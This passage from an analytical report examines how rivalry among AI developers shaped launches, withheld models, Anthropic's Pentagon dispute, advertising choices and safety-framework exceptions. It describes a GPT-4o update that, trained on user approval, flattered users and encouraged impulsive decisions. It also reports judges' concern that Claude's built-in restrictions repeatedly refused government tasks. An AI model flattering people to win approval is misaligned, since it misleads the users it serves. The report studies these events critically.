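*CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) describes a television interview in which Google's chief executive stressed Bard's weaknesses. Fortune's *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* reports that in 2025 Pichai admitted OpenAI had released a chatbot first, and said that Google would otherwise probably have launched its own a few months later. If that means a few months after November 2022, Bard came out roughly when it would have anyway. Google's code red may have affected the launch date less than it affected how many people worked on AI and how much risk the company accepted.

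### GPT-4o's week of safety tests

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened I/O, its annual developer conference. Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*, thought OpenAI might have drawn some attention away from Google, and Fortune (2024) called the launch "preemptive". The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before the conference and had given safety staff nine days to run their tests.

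The Washington Post described the same time pressure in July 2024, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, but did not name a rival as the cause. Three people who spoke anonymously told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that the safety team felt pressure to meet it. The model, GPT-4o, was the first big test of the company's new preparedness framework, a policy for testing whether a model could help with catastrophes such as biological attacks. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week.

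A member of OpenAI's preparedness team acknowledged to the Post that the timing was "squeezed" but thought a week was enough to complete the tests. He said that in April he and senior executives had agreed on a fallback plan to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the new one showed anything alarming. By his account, his team also rehearsed the tests in advance and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

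These preparations make the week look less reckless, but they could not give the team time to think about unexpected results. The team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the findings and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time to study them. The team member recalled people saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, said it had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work, and promised more time in future.

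In results published in August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk in three of the four categories of danger and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. The framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium. OpenAI also said that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model. No catastrophe of the kind the tests covered has come to light. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on long-term AI risks, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

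### The update that flattered its users

A year later, GPT-4o had another problem, which those tests did not cover. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version to ChatGPT users that flattered them, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal, combined with several other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery under control.

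*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of ChatGPT and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing how they responded. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

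The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off, and some members discussed the flattery among themselves. But OpenAI had no formal test for flattery that could block a launch, so the testers had only their impressions to set against good scores and happy users. OpenAI released HH and later said this was "the wrong call".

The trial was badly suited to catching this fault. Suppose 60 percent of users approve when a chatbot praises their business plan, and 50 percent approve when it points out the plan's flaws. A trial lasting a few days will favour praise, because the business won't fail until months later. OpenAI had also used user approval both to train the model and to choose the winner of the trial. If training on approval had made the model worse, measuring approval again was unlikely to reveal it. In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy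 in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

None of these accounts ties the release to a particular rival's launch. A shortage of time was not the main problem, since staff had raised the right concern before the release and a test was possible. Anthropic had developed one for flattery in 2022. Some OpenAI staff had also warned earlier that relying too much on users' preferences could make the model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025).

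After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to its March version, which was also too flattering. It chose that version because an older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including three who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. OpenAI says it is unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

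OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, released in August, flattered users less, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

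### Did subscriptions make the mistake likelier?

In April 2025 most of OpenAI's revenue came from subscriptions, and ChatGPT did not yet carry advertising. A subscriber paying $20 a month who stays for 14 months instead of 12 brings in another $40. Daily use is an early sign that a subscriber will stay or that a free user will subscribe, so OpenAI had a clear reason to favor HH. Turley's team began to track how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, when OpenAI was learning to sell a consumer product. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time because researchers didn't see why usage mattered.

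Advertising would have made HH even more attractive, because advertising also rewards longer conversations. Praise is less likely to win over customers who pay by the task and check the work.

Flattery also appears without this commercial motive. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers found it in Claude and in models from OpenAI and Meta, and traced it partly to training on people's preferences. Subscriptions probably didn't cause the flattery, but they made it easier to mistake for success. No comparable inside account exists of a developer that charges mainly by use, so nobody can check whether such a developer would have listened to its testers.

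### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a public ranking based on people's comparisons of two models' answers. On 1 December, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

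According to PPC Land, the projects OpenAI postponed included advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman also wanted to pause work on the video app Sora for eight weeks. OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly, announcing its tests of adverts in January, but it was willing to put off a new source of revenue to protect the quality of its main product.

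OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after its code red memo. The release came 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had followed GPT-5 by 97 days. Before the launch, 9to5Mac wrote that OpenAI would reportedly release its next model sooner than expected because of the code red.

OpenAI disputed this. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes applications chief Fidji Simo as saying that the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Simo said GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months, and other executives said selected customers had tested it for several weeks. If so, OpenAI had a working model before Altman wrote the memo, but it could still have moved the launch forward by a week or two.

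The Journal article reprinted by Low supports that possibility. It says executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. The article doesn't say these employees were worried about safety, and nobody has reported that OpenAI dropped safety tests to meet the date. Simo said the model improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety" and that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures.

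The memo's instructions for improving ChatGPT raise a more specific concern. OpenAI had said seven months earlier that it relied too much on users' approval, yet it responded to a rival by seeking more of it. Altman asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped to make GPT-4o flatter people, and gave the top of LM Arena as an example of the goal. He reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of using such data, and a spokesperson said the company balanced users' feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

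Two weeks later, in the interview *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, Altman called code reds "relatively low stakes" and said that Gemini 3 had so far done less damage than OpenAI had feared. He compared a new competitor to a pandemic, in which early action is worth much more than late action. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude. Altman expected one or two a year, each lasting six to eight weeks, according to Windows Central. Two eight-week code reds would take up nearly a third of the year, so OpenAI would regularly be hurrying in response to rivals.

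### Two launches in one morning

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent. The two came out that day within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). OpenAI released its model second, according to *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026).

*OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*, a VentureBeat article, describes OpenAI's launch as timed to coincide with Anthropic's. According to the article, both companies had scheduled their announcements for 10 a.m. Pacific time. Anthropic then reportedly moved its own forward by about 15 minutes, which would have won it some attention but made no difference to testing.

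Nobody outside the companies appears to know whether either launch had moved by days or weeks. The shared hour is weak evidence, since American technology companies often announce products at 10 a.m. Pacific time. The shared day is a little stronger, but a coincidence is still quite possible. If each company launched five models a year on random working days, there would be about a 10 percent chance in a given year that both would launch a model on the same day.

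OpenAI and Anthropic were watching each other. On Monday of that week, OpenAI launched a desktop app for Codex, and on Tuesday Altman announced that he had hired a safety researcher from Anthropic to lead OpenAI's preparedness work (Tech Brew, 2026). On Wednesday, Anthropic unveiled Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Altman called the Super Bowl ads "clearly dishonest" (Fortune, 2026). None of this shows that either company cut its preparations short.

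### Who hurried, and what gave way

The table separates the two GPT-4o releases because the causes were different.

| Release | The company's position | Evidence that a rival mattered | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, early 2023 | Behind in chatbots | Strong | Other projects and, reportedly, some safety review |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Ahead in users | The date, and anonymous sources | Time for safety tests |
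| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Ahead in users | General pressure to grow | Testers' doubts |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Ahead in users, behind on some rankings | Strong for the code red, disputed for the date | Other products, and more time to improve the model |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Anthropic ahead in coding tools | Only the timing | Nothing known |

Google hurried when it was behind, but OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's tests when ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot. In December 2025 OpenAI still had more than 800 million weekly users but had lost its lead on some rankings and among business customers. These cases only partly support the tentative finding from laboratory experiments that players who fall behind take more risks, because companies with a lead also hurry when they think they could lose it.

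Safety work was most clearly cut short in May 2024, when leaders set a launch date and the final model arrived shortly before it. Testing was the last task left, so the delay reduced the time for it. By contrast, OpenAI apparently had a working version of GPT-5.2 weeks in advance and could free up staff and chips by postponing other products. A rival's launch may therefore harm testing most when a company has already set a date, publicly or privately, and its model is late.

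### Why these cases can't be counted

Outsiders learned about GPT-4o's tests because unhappy employees talked to reporters, about the flattering update because users complained within hours, and about the code red memo because someone leaked it. A rushed launch leaves no such record if nothing goes wrong and nobody talks, and a company that quietly takes another week for testing doesn't make the news either.

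Public reports may not show which developer rushes launches more often. Suppose one developer rushes 10 of its 40 launches and another rushes 30 of 40, but the public learns of only four rushed launches at each. Their records would look the same, although the second developer rushes three times as often. Confidentiality agreements could cause this by keeping a larger share of one developer's rushed launches secret. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release their staff from such agreements so that they could warn the public about risks.

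OpenAI features in three of these four episodes, but that doesn't show that it hurries more than its rivals. Reporters follow it closely, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 of its current and former employees. It also published a detailed review of its own mistake, and a developer that said nothing after a similar failure would look more careful.

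## Releases withheld and revenue refused for stated safety reasons

Developers have also withheld models or turned down money, citing safety. How much such a choice reveals depends on what it cost and whether a company that cared only about profit would have done the same. Outsiders have to estimate both, because nobody can observe the sales a company didn't make.

### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

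Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company explained in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT by then, and it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic opened Claude to customers. Anthropic had waited most of a year and no longer had a lead.

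With hindsight, Anthropic's wait looks very expensive. ChatGPT had about 50 million paying subscribers by February 2026, who would bring in $12 billion a year if they all paid $20 a month. If Anthropic had won a quarter of them by launching first, it would have gained $3 billion a year.

Even a company interested only in profit might have waited to release a chatbot in 2022, as Anthropic did. Anthropic was small, had few chips, and could not have served as many people as ChatGPT did in its early days. Nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and Google also waited, although it had plenty of money and its own conversational model. Anthropic's decision may have delayed the race between developers by about half a year, until the release of ChatGPT started it anyway.

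### Two months of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to put on general sale. The company instead gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. The first partners included Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products.

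Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The company expected that many other developers might have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and release them without similar safeguards.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI, a rival developer, released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and sold it widely, with safeguards meant to block attacks. About a week later, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish the attack and did about as well as Mythos Preview on its other hacking tests.

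By early June, Anthropic was selling a premium model, Fable 5, through its API and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds (Weiss Ratings, *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*). It kept the Mythos models restricted. Days later, Anthropic withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals from using them (Fortune, 2026), so the withdrawal was not an act of restraint.

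The two-month wait probably cost Anthropic a moderate amount. If a model as strong as Mythos had raised the company's revenue by 10 percent for eight weeks, it would have gained about $0.7 billion. The true loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic was short of chips and those running Mythos could not have served anyone else.

The limited release also benefited Anthropic commercially. It brought enormous publicity, introduced the company's best model to banks and cloud companies, and reduced the chance that a customer would use Claude in a disastrous attack. A profit-seeking company short of chips might have made the same choice, though it would have had less reason to give the model away.

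### OpenAI's vetted customers and Moonshot's missing data

OpenAI instead reserves fuller help with security work for people who prove their identity, under a scheme it began in February 2026, Trusted Access for Cyber. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, it offered vetted security professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer of their requests.

OpenAI gave up little by limiting the more permissive model to vetted customers, because everyone else could still buy the ordinary one. It lost only what unvetted customers would have paid for the permissive version. It also gained customers, since a security firm has little use for a model that refuses to examine malicious software. The scheme has no set end date, and OpenAI has widened it over time. A company that cared only about profit would probably run something similar to avoid lawsuits and satisfy security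 firms.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement, but it failed twice as many of the test's tasks as it would have without the removal.

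Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its refusals, and the developer can't withdraw it or vet its users. Adding knowledge the model never learned is harder, although someone with enough data and chips could train it in. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is therefore one of the few precautions that last after an open-weight release.

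Moonshot's choice seems to have cost it little business. Most customers don't need a model that can carry out cyberattacks, and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reported in early December that K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on one independent index. Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid restrictions by Chinese or foreign governments. Its choice shows that a developer behind the frontier will accept a worse score on a prominent test, but it doesn't show how much revenue the developer would give up.

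### Anthropic's two conditions for the Pentagon

Anthropic risked far more in its dispute with the Pentagon. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

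In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

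Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

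The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.7 percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which Particle News puts at roughly $14 billion that February. Anthropic feared that the threatened punitive measures, if they took full effect, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026.

A company interested only in profit might have refused the department's terms in January to protect its reputation, but it would probably have given in after Hegseth's ultimatum. If it saw a one-in-four chance of losing $3 billion, its expected loss would be $750 million, and it would need to gain more than that in other business to justify refusing. Anthropic may have expected the courts to protect it or the department to back down. Even so, of the cases here, this one is the strongest evidence that a frontier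 developer will risk a lot of money for a stated principle. But the principle concerned how customers use a model, and upholding it did not require Anthropic to slow its research or delay a launch.

### OpenAI's agreement and the rush to Claude

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its contract allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes but referred to existing laws and policies that limit such surveillance and weapons. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and with security-cleared staff involved.

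The two companies differed over whether existing law was enough. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even if the law permitted something Anthropic considered dangerous. OpenAI relied on the law and on technical controls. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologised for the tone. Within days OpenAI and the department added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

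Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart the day after the ban. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that day as the day before. Anthropic reported record daily sign-ups and said it had over 60 percent more free users than in January. Some of this increase may have come from Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts earlier in the month.

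New users alone were unlikely to make up for the threatened losses. Anthropic would have needed more than 8 million extra year-round subscribers at $20 a month to replace $2 billion a year, and most people who try a free chatbot never pay. The effect on business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue, mattered more. More than 100 of them contacted the company with doubts about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

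### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and a designation under a military procurement law | A designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law |
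| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: let the designation stand for the time being |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two to one |

Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. The government based its reasons on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it cannot access, change or shut down the models the department runs. The official who wrote the memo had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal decision, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

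The majority of the appeals court in Washington thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. The judges observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

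The judges disagreed partly about what makes a supplier dangerous. Lin looked for evidence of possible sabotage and found none. The Washington majority accepted that a model might be a risk just because it refuses a task at the wrong moment, which means a safety feature can disqualify a product. One known refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the national security version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

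For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but other agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it for unrelated work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

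Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, so its total sales show no sign of serious damage. It could still have lost business while growing. Defense News reports that Anthropic claims the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in lost business, while Lin's order describes losses on that scale as something the company feared if the measures took full effect. According to Nolan, the S-1 warns that the fight could harm Anthropic's reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

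Claude's abilities gave Anthropic some protection, because agencies would have had less reason to keep talking to a company whose model they could easily replace. The company briefed officials on Mythos before its release, and on 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos around that time.

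### Who should pay for free chatbots?

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep advertising out of Claude. It argued that people tell a chatbot private things and should not have to wonder whether its answer serves an advertiser. Someone who mentions sleeping badly, for example, might need to talk about stress, but a company that earns money from adverts would have a reason to make its assistant steer the conversation towards something to buy. Anthropic said it would explain why if it changed this policy.

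OpenAI defends advertising by arguing that most people can't or won't pay for AI. Only about one ChatGPT user in eighteen subscribes, and adverts help cover the cost of serving the rest. Altman accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people. OpenAI promised not to sell users' conversations to advertisers, optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it, or show adverts near sensitive subjects such as mental health.

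Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned when the company began testing adverts. Hitzig feared that OpenAI would face growing financial pressure to break its own rules and exploit what people had confided to ChatGPT, but did not consider advertising wrong in itself. Hitzig also rejected the idea that the only alternative to adverts was a service for the wealthy, and suggested that businesses profiting from AI could subsidise free users.

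Refusing adverts cost Anthropic very little. OpenAI's trial of adverts reached about $100 million of annualised revenue within six weeks. If Claude had a tenth of ChatGPT's audience and earned as much from each user, adverts would have brought in about $10 million a year at that stage, less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue. An analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* considers Claude uncompetitive as a consumer product. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so reassuring them with a promise not to run adverts is probably worth more than the advertising revenue. OpenAI would have to give up much more revenue to make the same promise, and many of its users would get a worse free service.

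### Do buyers ask for safety?

In a 2024 survey of business technology buyers by Menlo Ventures, 46 percent of those who had switched models gave security and safety as a reason, slightly more than named price or performance. This is some of the most direct evidence that safety attracts customers, but it is weak. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, and the survey combined security and safety in one answer, so a bank worried about leaking its customers' data would choose the same answer as one worried about catastrophic misuse. Buyers' answers may also not match their behavior. The companies that moved from Claude to OpenAI's models in autumn 2026 gave price, free credits and engineering support as their reasons.

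Procurement rules are stronger evidence because a supplier that doesn't meet them can't make the sale. Before the dispute, Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and the highest levels of federal cloud security certification for unclassified work. These requirements reward security that an inspector can check, but not an extra month spent looking for dangerous behaviour in a new model.

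Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", which conflicts with some safety restrictions. At the February meeting he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. A supplier that insists on stricter terms than its rivals can therefore lose the customer, however safe or capable its model is.

Recruits seem to care more about safety. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic was also growing quickly and its shares were rising in value, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from its reputation for safety. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, acting in a personal capacity and with no prospect of higher pay. This fits Amodei's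 view that recruits reward responsible practices, though it doesn't show what they would give up for those practices.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think Anthropic warns of danger to make its products sound impressive, since calling a product too powerful to release also tells customers that it is powerful. OpenAI faced the same criticism in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. It released the model about nine months later, after finding little evidence of misuse.

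Independent tests make it unlikely that the claims about Mythos were pure exaggeration, since the model could carry out an attack that no earlier model had finished. The tests don't show why Anthropic publicised it so heavily, because a sincere warning can also be good advertising.

The suspicion that safety warnings are marketing returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning weeks before the company published its S-1. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) accepts that talk of catastrophe has helped Anthropic commercially, but points out that no bank preparing to sell a company's shares wants headlines about extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a mock risk factor that staff might leave if the company stopped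 letting them frighten people.

The S-1 is a better test of the theory. If Anthropic believed that danger helped it sell, it should have emphasised the danger to investors. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it played the danger down. Perhaps warnings attract recruits and some customers but frighten shareholders, in which case Anthropic has a commercial reason to give each audience a different account.

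### Can a careful company make the race worse?

A more serious criticism is that Anthropic is sincere about safety but speeds up the race anyway. Each improvement in Claude gives Anthropic's rivals something to catch up with. OpenAI has declared a code red over Claude and has shifted its business towards coding, where Anthropic was ahead. In Gan's economic model, going from two developers to three shortens the takeoff from about 28 months to 18, though the model treats all three as equally careful.

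Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. It says this lets them study the most capable models, show that precautions are practical, and influence regulation and other companies. This argument justifies taking part only if Anthropic's influence reduces the danger by more than its added competition increases it.

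There are some signs that developers influence each other's safety practices. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees'. About a month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, to assess its models from inside the company. The timing suggests that OpenAI was following Anthropic, although both companies were under political pressure to accept more oversight. Letting evaluators in also costs a company far less than slowing down.

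In 2022, Anthropic kept Claude off the market partly to avoid speeding up the field. It now tells investors that it must automate AI research or lose to its rivals. The frontier argument can justify either policy because it includes no standard for how fast a company must move to have influence. A company could therefore keep accelerating for commercial reasons while sincerely believing that safety requires it.

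Several people who resigned in 2026 had lost confidence in their employers' judgement. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote in a letter when he left in February that "the world is in peril". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the Pentagon agreement. She said the company had announced the agreement before properly defining its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

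Coxon left the industry on 8 September after three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to State of AI, Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. Coxon still considered the safety work there sincere, but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

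The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 percent and admitted that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning a superintelligent system. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about future ones that could improve themselves. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, although Coxon had concluded from much the same view that neither company was acting responsibly.

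## Written commitments and what they say about rivals

Anthropic's decisions to withhold Claude and to refuse the Pentagon's terms were one-offs. Developers also state in advance when they would hold back. They do this in safety frameworks, published policies that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025. Nine set conditions for stopping a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. Amazon and xAI, for example, set conditions only for releases.

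California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to comply with what they publish. But a developer that uses an exception in its own framework is still complying, so the exceptions matter as much as the promises, and several of the exceptions depend on what rivals do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety standard it had set for models of that ability. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not for the loss of customers to a careless American company.

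The second version, from October 2024, added an exception for ordinary rivals. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

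A company can also loosen a requirement by rewriting it, without mentioning rivals. In May 2025, about a week before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, removing theft by sophisticated insiders from what the standard covered. The policy still led Anthropic to launch Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude, because the company could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction.

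In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally. The company now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It commits to delaying development only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In place of the pause, the company promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

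Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions hold, and the first may never hold in a close race. In late October 2026, one testing firm scored the best widely sold models from Anthropic and OpenAI one point apart. If every developer's policy applied only to a clear leader, perhaps none would have to slow down when several were level, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

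OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. METR still listed that version as OpenAI's framework in December 2025. If a rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective than the other AI developer".

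Google DeepMind's exception is broader. The company argued in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which a third version replaced that September, that some precautions do much less good unless every developer of very capable models takes them. It therefore presented them as recommendations to the industry. It said its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike OpenAI, it set no test it had to pass before using this exception.

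A rival's release can also change whether a model counts as dangerous under a company's framework, depending on what the framework compares the model with. The excerpts METR collected show that Meta considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, this test means that Meta's model no longer crosses the threshold once another company releases a model that can do the same damage. OpenAI instead compares the help its model gives a novice making a biological weapon with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. A rival's release doesn't change either baseline, so a model that needed safeguards before the release still needs them afterwards.

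### A realistic exception or a race to the bottom?

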